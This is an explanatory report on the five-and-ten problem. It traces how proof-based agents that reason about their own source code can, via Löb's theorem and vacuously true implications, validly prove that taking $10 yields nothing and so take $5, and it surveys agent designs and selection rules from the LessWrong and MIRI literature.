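# The five-and-ten problem and spurious proofs in proof-based agents

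## The choice between $5 and $10, and the logic it needs

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle about agents that can reason about their own programs. It comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and the agent may take exactly one. It cares only about money, knows what each bill is worth, and knows that nobody will reward or punish it afterwards. It also has the complete text of its own program, which will make the choice. A sensible agent takes the $10, but some natural ways of building such an agent produce one that takes the $5. In the most important version of the problem, every step of that agent's reasoning is valid.

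Let A be the agent's output, either 5 or 10, and let U be the resulting utility, measured in dollars. If A is 5 then U is 5, and if A is 10 then U is 10. Unlike Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle in this area, this one has no predictor who has foreseen the choice and arranged the prizes accordingly.

To choose between actions, an agent has to suppose that it takes each one and compare the results. A chess program tries each legal move on an internal board, scores the resulting position and plays the move with the best score. The internal board doesn't include the chess program, so supposing a move that the program will never play causes no contradiction. The agent choosing between $5 and $10 has a model of the world that includes its own program, and that program determines its action, A. If the program in fact outputs 10, then "A=5" is false in the same way as a wrong multiplication,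 and anyone with the program text and enough time could refute it. The agent still has to work out what it would get if A were 5.

It helps a little that the agent has not yet worked out its own choice. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a LessWrong post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this kind of ignorance with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that will both compute 123 × 456. Someone may know the exact physical state of both machines and still not know what they will display, because they haven't done the multiplication. An agent that has read its own source code can be equally ignorant of its own output. Until it works out its choice, it can suppose either value of A and meet no contradiction. But its own reasoning ends that ignorance, and it may use whatever it can derive about how it chooses when it reasons about a supposed value of A.

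### The argument from "I maximise money"

The simplest version of the error needs no formal logic. In LessWrong's wiki entry on the problem, *5-and-10*, the agent knows that it always takes the larger amount of money. It reasons that if it takes the $5, the $5 must be more money than the $10. It concludes that taking the $5 is better, and does so.

In other settings this inference is sound. If a reliable money-maximiser looks into two envelopes and picks the left one, an onlooker should conclude that the left one holds more. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to oneself in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009): someone who forgot a decision, then learned from a trustworthy source which option they had picked, would rightly conclude that they had judged it the best. He compares two conditionals about the Kennedy assassination. Someone who learns that Lee Harvey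 Oswald did not shoot Kennedy should conclude that somebody else did, but it doesn't follow that if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, somebody else would have. The money-maximiser argument takes reasoning suited to learning what one did and uses it to decide what to do. A commenter on the earlier Yudkowsky post recalls a clearer example of the mistake from a book by the computer scientist Gary Drescher: a man notices that people usually cross the street only when it is safe, and concludes that he can make the street safe by deciding to cross.

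Drescher introduced the puzzle to this literature in an August 2009 comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Instead of bills, his agent chooses among actions A1 to An, where Ai is worth exactly i. The agent first values A7 at 7. It then reasons that, since it maximises utility and knows of an option worth 7, choosing A6 would mean that A6 is worth at least 7, which contradicts the fact that A6 is worth 6. Drescher was interested in how to avoid this contradiction, though it did not surprise him that a false supposition led to one. His way out is to forbid the agent to use some of the facts it knows while it evaluates a supposed action. The agent gets the right answer, 6, if it sets aside the fact that it maximises utility, but it concludes that A6 is worth at least 7 if it instead sets aside the fact that A6 is worth 6.

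Drescher thought that decision theories differ mostly in which facts they let the agent hold fixed. Causal decision theory, in which an agent weighs only what its act would cause, lets the agent use physical law as applied to the future and every fact about the past and present except those about its own decision-making. An agent that may also use facts about the future ends up a fatalist. He suggested that the agent choose which facts to omit by asking which omission leads to the best outcome. Yudkowsky replied that this rule has to start from some base theory, and that different base theories may lead to different results.

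Yudkowsky's remedy was surgery on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent removes the arrows leading into the node for its own output, sets that node to A6, and recomputes only the nodes downstream of it. The value of A6 relative to A7 is upstream, among the reasons for the choice, so supposing that the agent outputs A6 does not change it. Drescher agreed that this avoids the mistake.

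Wei Dai, a programmer who often took part in these discussions, thought no surgery was needed. Shortly before, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he had described an agent that has access to its own source code S and considers what follows if S returns one output instead of another. He modeled the world as a program that calls S. To evaluate A6, the agent replaces the call to S with the instruction "return A6", runs the world program and reads off the utility. The agent never infers that A6 must have been the better option, because S isn't programmed to make that inference.

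For two bills on a table, this works. Replacing the call with 5 makes the world program return $5, and replacing it with 10 makes it return $10. Yudkowsky objected that an agent which is physically part of its world cannot be separated from it so cleanly. Its transistors exert gravity on their surroundings, and their states depend on a computation it has not finished. Dai's post contains a more practical difficulty. The world may include another program that is written differently from S but always gives the same output. Replacing calls to S misses that program, and to account for it an agent has to work out what follows logically from its own output. Dai left this job to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". An agent that uses formal proof for it is a proof-based agent, which chooses its action by searching for proofs about what each action implies. The rest of this report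 is about such agents.

The money-maximiser ends up believing that $5 is more than $10, even though it had the means to know this was false. The proof-based agent values both bills correctly, but it proves "if I take $10, I get $0" and takes the $5, which makes the statement true. A repair that only stops an agent from inferring "I chose it, so it must be best" does not fix this second failure.

The name was in use by January 2012. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, listed the "5-and-10 problem" in *So You Want to Save the World* among the bugs still to fix in Yudkowsky's theory. He credited Drescher with describing the problem, though without the 5-and-10 illustration. It is unclear who replaced the numbered actions with two bills.

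### Formal systems, provability and self-reference

A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, and a theorem is the last line of some proof. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a program can do it. A program can also go through all possible proofs one after another.

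The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms govern the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. PA can be used to reason about agents because any text, including a program or a proof, can be coded as a number, which turns a claim about what a program does into a claim about numbers. The lecture notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* describe this coding. PA can also settle each case of any yes-or-no question that a mechanical procedure can settle. Whether a given program halts with output 5 within a given number of steps is such a question. So if the agent does output 5, then "A=5" is a theorem of PA.

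A formal system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system proves everything and is useless. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system may be unsound. An exercise in the notes gives the example of PA with the added axiom "PA proves a contradiction". If this enlarged system were inconsistent, PA would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this strength. So if PA is consistent, the enlarged system is also consistent, but its new axiom is false.

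If PA is sound, as almost all mathematicians believe, an agent that relies on it will never prove a false statement about the consequences of its actions, so any harm must come from true statements it proves.

The symbol □P means "P is provable in the agent's formal system". If that system is PA, □P is itself a statement of arithmetic, namely that some number codes a PA proof of P. □P is easy to confuse with P, but they are different claims. If P is "0=1", for example, □P is the claim that a PA proof of 0=1 exists.

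The agent also needs a way to refer to its own source code. A program cannot simply contain its full text as a quotation, because the quotation would have to contain a quotation of itself, and so on forever. Quining, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, avoids this by splitting the program into two halves. The first half stores a copy of the second half as data. The second half contains instructions to write out that data twice, first in quotation marks to reproduce the first half, then without them to reproduce the second. The result is the program's full text, which the program can print or pass to a proof search. Yudkowsky means the same device when he mentions a "self-replicating recipe" by which a computation can refer to its own result.

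The diagonal lemma is arithmetic's counterpart of quining. For any property that PA can express, there is a sentence S such that PA proves "S is true if and only if S has that property". Gödel used the lemma to build a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Löb's theorem depends on it too.

### "If–then" in standard logic

Proof-based agents evaluate actions using statements such as "A=10 → U=10", which means that if the agent outputs 10, the utility is 10. This text calls such statements action implications. The arrow is the material implication of standard logic, so the truth of an action implication depends only on whether each of its two parts is true.

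| P | Q | P → Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A material implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So "if 7 is even, then 7 is greater than 100" is true just because 7 is odd. Logicians call such an implication vacuously true.

Now suppose that the agent takes the $5. Then "A=10" is false, so every implication that begins with it is true, including "A=10 → U=10", "A=10 → U=0" and "A=10 → U=1,000,000". These don't contradict one another, because they would conflict only if A were 10. The first agrees with the rules of the world and the others are true only because "A=10" is false, but the truth table doesn't show this difference. Whether this arrow is the right "if–then" for making decisions is a question for later.

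The wiki entry *5-and-10* has a second argument, sometimes known as the heavy ghost problem, that relies directly on vacuous truth. The agent looks for the action that implies the highest utility. It reasons that $10 beats $5, so it will never take the $5. "I take the $5" is then false and implies any utility, however large, so the agent takes the $5. Here the agent overvalues the $5 instead of undervaluing the $10. But because the agent does take the $5, "I will never take the $5" was false, and no sound system could have proved it. Either the agent's system is unsound or the agent assumed without proof that it would choose sensibly. The entry adds that an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it may deduce about itself.

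### Löb's theorem

Because PA is sound, whatever it proves is true, and so "□P → P" is true for every statement P. One might expect PA to be able to prove all these harmless-looking statements. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it cannot. His theorem reads:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Löb's theorem says that PA can prove "if S is provable in PA, then S" only if it can prove S itself. Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin raised in 1952, whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Henkin's sentence H is constructed so that PA proves "□H → H", so by the theorem PA proves H.

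The proof needs the diagonal lemma and three conditions on □:

- C1: if PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- C2: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- C3: PA proves □P → □□P.

C1 holds because checking a given proof is a mechanical calculation, which PA can reproduce. C2 holds because joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P and adding Q as the last line gives a proof of Q. C3 is C1 carried out inside PA. Its full proof takes about a dozen tedious pages, so *The Unprovability of Consistency* omits it and refers readers to George Boolos's textbook on provability.

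Assume now that PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → P), for some sentence S, by the diagonal lemma
2. □(S → (□S → P)), from line 1 by C1
3. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 2 by C2, used twice
4. □S → □□S, by C3
5. □S → □P, from lines 3 and 4
6. □S → P, from line 5 and the assumption
7. S, from lines 1 and 6
8. □S, from line 7 by C1
9. P, from lines 6 and 8

The sentence S is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". The notes compare the argument to a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". If C is true, then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what C states. So C is true, and Santa Claus exists. This is Curry's paradox, and it would make arithmetic inconsistent if arithmetic could express its own truth. PA can express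 only provability, which is weaker, so the argument for S stops at line 5 unless "□P → P" is available for the particular P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let P be "0=1". Then "□P → P" is equivalent to "PA does not prove 0=1", which states that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it would also prove 0=1 by Löb's theorem. PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P, so an agent that reasons in PA can use the theorem in its own proofs.

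Löb's theorem is of little practical use for ordinary arithmetical statements, since the usual way to prove "□P → P" is to prove P first. But if a program acts on the proofs it finds, and its code ensures that a proof of P would lead it to make P true, then PA can prove "□P → P" from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P.

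## An agent that chooses by proving what its actions imply

Dai did not specify the subroutine that works out what follows from the agent's output. A year later, Vladimir Slepnev used a search for formal proofs to do this. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, starts from two programs. The world program takes no input and returns a number, the utility. It calls the agent program, which returns a number standing for an action. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent program can read the source code of both. The task is to write one agent program that makes the utility as high as possible for many different world programs that its author has not seen.

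Slepnev's agent works like this:

1. It goes through every proof up to a fixed maximum length.
2. Whenever a proof ends in an action implication, "A=a → U=u", it records the action a and the utility u.
3. After checking the last proof, it outputs the action with the highest recorded utility.

The agent never runs the world program, because the world program would call the agent, which would run the world program again, and neither would ever finish. Instead, the agent searches through proofs of limited length. There are finitely many of these, so the search always ends. If it ends without finding an action implication, Slepnev suggested that the agent could output a random action or zero. He called the method completely impractical, but his aim was to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own program can still compare the actions it might take.

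### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Action 1 is to take only the second box, and action 2 is to take both. In Slepnev's version the predictor is never wrong, because it predicts the agent by running it. In outline, the world program is:

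```
U():
    prediction = A()
    if prediction is 1:  second_box = 1,000,000
    otherwise:           second_box = 0
    choice = A()
    if choice is 1:      return second_box
    otherwise:           return second_box + 1,000
```

If A=1, both calls return 1, because they run the same program with no input. The second box then holds 1,000,000, which proves "A=1 → U=1,000,000". If A=2, both calls return 2, the second box is empty, and U = 0 + 1,000, which proves "A=2 → U=1,000". The agent finds both proofs, compares the two utilities and outputs 1. An agent that follows causal decision theory would take both boxes, because its choice cannot causally affect what they already hold, and would get $1,000.

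Each of the two proofs assumes an output of the agent program and derives the result from the world program, without analyzing the agent program itself. A proof that uses only how the world responds to an action, and not which action the agent takes, is called a natural proof. The natural proofs for the two bills are even simpler. They establish "A=5 → U=5" and "A=10 → U=10", and an agent that finds only these two proofs outputs 10.

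### Why the best implication comes true

The agent outputs only one action, so any implication that begins with another action has a false antecedent and is vacuously true. In Newcomb's problem, the agent proves "A=2 → U=1,000" and then outputs 1. Because A=2 is false, "A=2 → U=7" is also true. It may seem odd that an agent can choose well by comparing such statements.

Slepnev's answer is that the implication with the highest utility is not vacuous. The agent outputs the action it mentions, which makes its first part true. Since the implication is a theorem, its second part must then be true too, and the agent receives exactly the utility it expected. Slepnev's agent builds on the ideas of Vladimir Nesov, whose *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes the same step in terms of what the agent controls. Nesov pointed out that an agent usually cannot infer whether "A=1" is true but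 can make it true or false as it likes. By settling that statement, the agent also settles whatever follows from it, including the output of the world program.

This covers only the chosen action. The agent might still have chosen it because it proved a misleadingly low utility for a better action. A commenter on Slepnev's post explained why this doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem. Let x be the action the agent outputs, and let V be the highest utility it has proved for x.

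1. "A=x → U=V" is a theorem and A is x, so U is V. The agent cannot have proved any other value for x, because U has only one value.
2. Let y be the other action, and suppose that the agent has proved two different values for it. Then "A=y" implies that U equals two different numbers, which is a contradiction.
3. A contradiction implies every statement. So the agent can also prove "A=y → U=u" for any number u it likes, including numbers above V.
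4. The agent outputs the action with the highest proved utility, so it would have output y and not x. Hence it has proved at most one value for y.
5. The natural proofs already supply one value for each action, 1,000,000 and 1,000. These are therefore the only values the agent proves, and it outputs 1.

Steps 2 and 3 explain why a contradiction shows up as a huge utility. An ordinary reasoner that derives a contradiction from a supposition drops the supposition, but Slepnev's agent treats it as an action with unlimited rewards and takes it. Suppose the agent with the two bills proves both "A=10 → U=10" and "A=10 → U=0". These imply "A≠10", from which it proves "A=10 → U=1,000,000". It then outputs 10, although it has just proved that it won't. PA can reproduce the agent's finite run step by step, so it also proves "A=10" and is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the agent therefore never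 proves both implications. A spurious proof is a valid proof of an action implication that holds only because the agent does not take that action. A commenter on Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) realised that a long enough search would also find the natural proofs, and the reply was that these "kill" the spurious ones. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the line of work that Dai's post began.)

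The length limit must leave room for the natural proofs and for the few extra lines that derive a contradiction from two different utility values, then a huge utility from that contradiction. Otherwise, the agent could find "A=10 → U=0" and stop before finding anything that conflicts with it.

The limit on proof length also keeps the agent from finding some true but useless theorems. If the agent outputs 10, PA proves "A≠5" by going through the agent's whole run, and "A=5 → U=1,000,000" follows vacuously. But a proof of this kind has to reproduce the entire search, including the checking of every proof up to the limit, so it is too long for the search to include.

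One reader asked why the agent cannot follow the commenter's argument. If it did, it would conclude that it will output 1, infer "A≠2", and so be able to prove any utility for action 2. But the argument relies on PA being consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot prove that. To predict its own choice this way, the agent would have to show that it will find no proof of a higher utility, and an inconsistent system would contain such a proof.

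The argument also depends on the agent acting on what it proves. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a case where this doesn't happen. (A counterpossible is a supposition that is logically impossible, such as a program's returning something other than what it returns.) Their procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, trying every action for each, and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. It uses a provability oracle, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether a statement is provable, so it needs no limit on proof length. Suppose the procedure is used to find the best action for a different program, one that always outputs Low, where the actions High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. It begins with outcome 3. If it tries Med before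 High, it finds that PA proves "A=Med → U=3", because PA proves that the program never outputs Med. The procedure therefore returns Med as the best action. The program still outputs Low, so the theorem remains true. An agent that ran the procedure on itself would have output Med and refuted the theorem. Slepnev had warned that his agent would "fail miserably" if it reasoned about another agent as it reasons about itself.

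An agent can use only true implications and still choose badly. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that works with probabilities instead of proofs. The agent's probability function assigns 99% to both "A=1 → U=1" and "A=2 → U=5", so the agent outputs 2 and receives 5. Both implications are then true, the first one vacuously, so a rule that penalized the function for believing falsehoods would not penalize it here. Slepnev's agent avoids this error because it collects every implication it can prove within the limit, which would include "A=1 → U=1,000". If it also proved "A=1 → U=1", it could derive a contradiction from A=1 and so prove that action 1 yields a huge utility.

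### Three rules for selecting an action

Slepnev's agent compares the highest values it finds, but later discussions often use agents that search for the same implications and choose an action differently. The two kinds of agent behave very differently when they can prove "A≠10", and therefore can prove every implication beginning with "A=10".

Under the highest-value rule, the agent collects all the implications it can prove and takes the action with the highest proven utility. Slepnev's 2010 agent uses this rule with a limit on proof length, and Soares and Fallenstein's procedure amounts to the same rule with an oracle.

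Under the first-value rule, the agent keeps the first utility it proves for each action and then compares these utilities. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), the agent starts with a precaution. If it has proved that it will not take some action, it takes that action. Otherwise, it finds "some" provable utility for each action. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) states the rule without the precaution. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA proves for that action.

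An agent using a one-sided test takes a default action unless it can prove that another is better. Here the default is to take the $10, and the agent takes the $5 only if it finds a proof of "A=5 → U=u" and "A=10 → U=v" with u greater than v. Participants in the 2010 discussion considered tests of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their agent would defect unless it could prove that cooperating was better.

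| Selection rule | What the agent does if it can prove A≠10 | Does the theorem survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value found | Finds the highest possible utility for $10 and takes the $10 | No |
| First value found for each action | Stores for $10 whichever utility it tries first | Yes, if that utility is below 5 |
| One-sided test, default $10 | Proves that $5 is better and takes the $5 | Yes |

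Under the highest-value rule, an agent that finds a proof of "A≠10" takes the $10, which contradicts the proof. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof that the agent can find.

Suppose the agent uses the first-value rule and tries the possible utilities in the order 0, 5, 10. For the $10, it starts with "A=10 → U=0". PA proves this from "A≠10", so the agent stores 0 and never tries "A=10 → U=10", which PA can also prove. For the $5, it cannot prove "A=5 → U=0", since that would require proving "A≠5", so it stores 5. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5. "A≠10" is true, and every step of the reasoning is valid. If the agent tries 10 first, it stores 10 for the $10 and takes it, so "A≠10" is false. Whether PA can prove "A≠10" therefore depends on the order in which the agent tries the utilities. Benson-Tilsen worked out which action the agent takes for any given order.

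The one-sided test is vulnerable only to spurious proofs about the default action, taking the $10. If the agent proves "A≠10", it also proves "A=10 → U=0", and it proves "A=5 → U=5" from the world program. Together these pass the test, so it takes the $5. If it could prove "A≠5" instead, it would prove "A=5 → U=100" and "A=10 → U=10". These also pass the test, so it would take the $5, contradicting its proof. A consistent system may therefore prove that the agent rejects the default, but never that it rejects the $5.

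The one-sided test appealed to people trying to get two agents to cooperate by reading each other's programs, because it made the agents much easier to reason about. One participant observed that to know what such an agent does, it is often enough to know that a certain proof exists. Under the highest-value rule, one must also know that no proof of a higher utility exists, and the agent cannot establish that about itself. But the one-sided agent can also reason about itself this way. It can see from its own code that a proof of "A≠10" would lead it to take the $5, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove "A≠10".

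The highest-value rule seems preferable, and *A simple approach to 5-and-10* (2018), a LessWrong post, gives a short argument for it. Its agents look for functions f that assign a utility to every action, together with a proof that U=f(A). An agent that stops at the first such function may find one that assigns 5 to the $5 and 0 to the $10. The post instead has the agent find every such function and take the action with the highest utility under any of them. The true function is among those found, so some function assigns 10 to the $10. To take the $5, the agent would need a function that assigns at least 10 to the $5, but taking the $5 would yield 5, which contradicts that function.

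It is hard for the agent to know when it has found every function. A reply to the post noted that an agent looking for just one function can stop once it finds one, while an agent looking for all of them needs an oracle or a length limit, and with a limit it is unclear whether the problem returns. Slepnev had also been dissatisfied with the limit in his own agent. In 2011 he called it a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines how large it should be. He added that dropping the limit and stopping at the first proofs found is no better, since the agent may find a silly implication before the serious one and then make it true by acting on it.

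### Why the agent does not simply substitute each action

Readers of the 2010 post asked why the agent needs proofs when it could use Dai's method of replacing the calls to itself with each action in turn. That method also solves the Newcomb program above, because both calls in it are plainly calls to the agent. Slepnev conceded that in such cases his own method adds "not much".

Nesov changed one line of the world program to show how substitution can fail. In his version, the predictor runs agent2, a program equivalent to the agent's but written differently. An agent that substitutes each action only for its own call treats the prediction as fixed. If the second box holds b, the agent calculates that action 1 returns b and action 2 returns b + 1,000, so it takes both boxes whatever b is. Because agent2 always returns the same output as the agent, the prediction is also 2, the second box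 is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A proof-based agent can do better if it can prove that agent2 returns the same output as it does. From "A=1" it then derives that the prediction is 1 and that U is 1,000,000, and it takes only the second box.

Nesov thought it harmful even to tell the agent where its output enters the world. He imagined a world program that receives the agent's action as a labelled input while agent2 still makes the prediction. The label could lead the agent to consider only how that input affects the payoff and to ignore the equally important effect of the prediction. He advised merging everything into a single program with no inputs and having the agent prove how the result depends on its action.

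A commenter on Slepnev's 2012 post proposed, as a compromise, rewriting the world as a function of the agent and trying different agents in it. The reply was that there are many ways to do this. One rewriting ignores its input and repeats the original program, which makes it useless. Another replaces one copy of the agent with the input but leaves in place a slightly altered copy that always behaves identically, so the agent defects against its own equivalent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Choosing the right rewriting requires already knowing which parts of the world depend on the agent.

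Soares and Fallenstein show how proof search handles the Prisoner's Dilemma when both players run the same program. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The procedure first looks for a proof that some action leads to a payoff of 3. The natural reasoning provides no such proof, because the two players always act alike. The procedure then tries 2, proves that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates. It has no separate step for recognising the opponent. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a method that represents each algorithm as a node in a diagram would handle an opponent written in another programming language, or deliberately obscured. A proof-based agent can handle such an opponent to the extent that PA can prove the two programs equivalent. PA may be too weak for this, particularly if the other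 program is itself searching for proofs about what the agent will do.

These advantages hold only in worlds where the utility depends on nothing about the agent except its output. Slepnev pointed out that a world program that can inspect the agent's text or time its computation could be written to penalise any particular agent. Benson-Tilsen makes the same restriction and acknowledges that, under this restriction, testing every possible policy in the agent's place would evaluate the actions correctly. He uses implications about the agent's own program instead because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise their copies.

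Substitution is enough to choose between the two bills, but the proof-based agent uses a method meant for harder problems. This method lets it use any theorem about its own program, because it finds copies of itself through such theorems. The agent therefore accepts a proof that starts from its own selection rule as readily as one that starts from the world's two payoffs.

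## How the agent proves that taking $10 yields nothing

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the best-known agent that defeats itself with such a proof. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute had by then renamed itself, and their survey covers the difficulties of building an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Their agent uses the one-sided test with the $10 as its default. In outline, the agent and its world are:

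```
A():
    search for proofs of "A=5 → U=x and A=10 → U=y",
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if there is a proof with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                       return 10

U():
    if A() is 10:  return 10
    if A() is 5:   return 5
```

Since x and y can each take three values, the agent looks for proofs of nine sentences. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of any of the three in which x is greater than y, which are those with (x, y) equal to (5, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 5). Proofs of the other six don't affect its choice. Since the $5 bill yields less than the $10 bill, one would expect none of the first three to have a proof.

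Demski and Garrabrant's agent stops searching after a while, but the argument is simplest if the search has no limit. An ordinary program that searched without limit would never reach its last line, because it could never rule out finding a proof later. The unlimited agent therefore needs a provability oracle to check whether any of the three sentences has a proof. It outputs 5 if one does and 10 if none does. Nobody could build this agent, but we can describe it in PA, since "some number codes a proof of this sentence" is a statement of arithmetic. The definition is circular, because the sentences mention A and A depends on whether they are provable, but the diagonal lemma allows this kind of circularity.

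### The derivation

Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0:

P: "A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=0"

The first half is plainly right and the second half looks absurd. PA nevertheless proves each of these lines:

1. □P → A=5. P is one of the sentences the agent looks for, and 5 is greater than 0. So if P has a proof, the agent outputs 5.
2. A=5 → U=5, from the world program.
3. A=5 → A≠10, because the agent has only one output.
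4. A≠10 → (A=10 → U=0), because a material implication with a false first part is true.
5. A=5 → P. Line 2 is the first half of P, and lines 3 and 4 give the second half.
6. □P → P, from lines 1 and 5.
7. P, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.
8. □P, from line 7, because PA can check any given proof.
9. A=5, from lines 1 and 8.

So P has a proof, the agent's search finds it, and the agent takes the $5. Every line except line 7 follows from the two programs and the truth table for "if–then". The proof the agent finds consists of lines 1 to 6 followed by the steps of the proof of Löb's theorem, applied to this P.

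The derivation never uses the value of the $10 bill. Line 1 uses the fact that 5 is greater than 0, and line 2 uses the fact that the $5 bill is worth $5. If the other bill were worth $1,000,000, every line would still hold, and the agent would still take the $5.

Without Löb's theorem, the first six lines are compatible with two outcomes. In the first, P has a proof, so the agent takes the $5 and P is true. In the second, none of the three sentences has a proof, so the agent takes the $10 and receives 10, which makes P false. Most people who read the program expect the second outcome, but Löb's theorem rules it out.

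The 2019 forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that the agent's rule amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I take the $5". By line 5, a proof of A=5 yields a proof of P. Conversely, if the agent takes the $5, it does so because one of the three sentences has a proof, and PA can check that proof and conclude that A=5. So "A=5" is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence. The post argues that a proof that one will do something is not a good reason to do it. This mistake is hard to see in the code, which appears to compare utilities.

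The same argument can also lead to good results. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, retells a theorem by Barász, Christiano and colleagues about FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. To see why, let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". PA can verify that if φ has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ. Unlike the five-and-ten agent, which acts on a proof about an action it never takes, FairBot acts on a proof about what its opponent will in fact do, and both players benefit.

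### From "provable" to "the agent acts on it"

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* doubts line 1, that PA can prove "□P → A=5". Even if P has a proof, the agent may first find a proof of an opposite sentence, such as "A=5 → U=0 and A=10 → U=10", stop there, and take the $10. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no opposite proof comes earlier in its search, which it can't do. Line 1 is provable for an agent that searches only for P, but the post finds that result less interesting, since such an agent is built to look for one arbitrary sentence and can only output 5 or search forever. The post suspects that the argument treats "P is provable" as if it meant "the agent finds a proof of P in its particular search".

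One reply asked which agent algorithm the author was testing, and the answer depends on that. Demski and Garrabrant's agent matches neither description. It considers nine sentences, but only three can affect its output, and a proof of any of the three makes it output 5. A proof of the opposite sentence does not stop the search. So if P has a proof, the agent outputs 5 regardless of what else it proves or in what order. Line 1 follows from the program text alone, without assuming anything about the order of proofs or the consistency of PA.

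The objection holds for an agent that stops at the first proof favouring either bill, because "□P → A=5" then needs a further argument about the search order. It also holds for a search with a time limit, because P could be provable and yet have no proof short enough for the agent to find. Line 1 would then fail as it stands, and the derivation would need a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length. An unlimited search avoids this problem. Levine says of the corresponding step for FairBot that if a proof exists, the program eventually finds it, and PA can verify this.

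The author's complaint that the second kind of agent can never output 10 also applies to Demski and Garrabrant's agent, whose last line never runs. Nobody wrote this into the program, which compares utilities and has a sensible default. A programmer reading the code needs the derivation, which uses Löb's theorem, to discover that the default is unreachable.

### Every theorem involved is true

When the agent outputs 5, the utility is 5. The nine sentences then have these truth values, and PA proves exactly the true ones:

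| Sentence | True and provable? | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=0 | Yes | It takes the $5 |
| A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=5 | Yes | None |
| A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=10 | Yes | None |
| The six that begin with A=5 → U=0 or A=5 → U=10 | No | Two of them would also make it take the $5 |

The third sentence describes the world correctly, and its natural proof follows directly from the world program. The agent can easily find this proof, but its code has no instruction for the case where y is greater than x, so the proof has no effect.

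The first and third sentences give different values for the $10. Together they imply "A≠10", which is true and which PA proves anyway. They would produce a contradiction only if PA also proved "A=10", and it does not. More generally, the system stays consistent because the agent and the world are defined within PA and add no axioms to it. Defining them doesn't change what PA can prove, so if PA is sound, everything the agent proves is true.

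Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious. Searching longer doesn't help the agent, because it only adds theorems and doesn't remove the one that makes the agent take the $5.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader asked why this should be hard when people take the $10 without any trouble. Demski replied that people can hold equally absurd beliefs about the option they reject. Someone who is certain of taking the $10 may find taking the $5 so unlike them that they can only imagine doing it if they had gone blind. That belief is harmless because they do take the $10. The agent instead knows that it takes the $5, and its absurd belief about the $10 keeps it from finding out that the $10 is better. Demski thought it hard for a human to end up in that position, but fairly easy for a formal reasoner that treats itself as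 one more part of the world.

Ian Televan, commenting on the same post, saw no failure to explain, because the program does not try to maximise utility. It is written to output 5 if it has a sentence with x greater than y and 10 if it doesn't, and here it has one, so it outputs 5. Televan also argued that nonsensical implications are harmless in themselves, since an agent that takes the action with the highest provable utility could accept "A=5 → U=0" and still take the $10.

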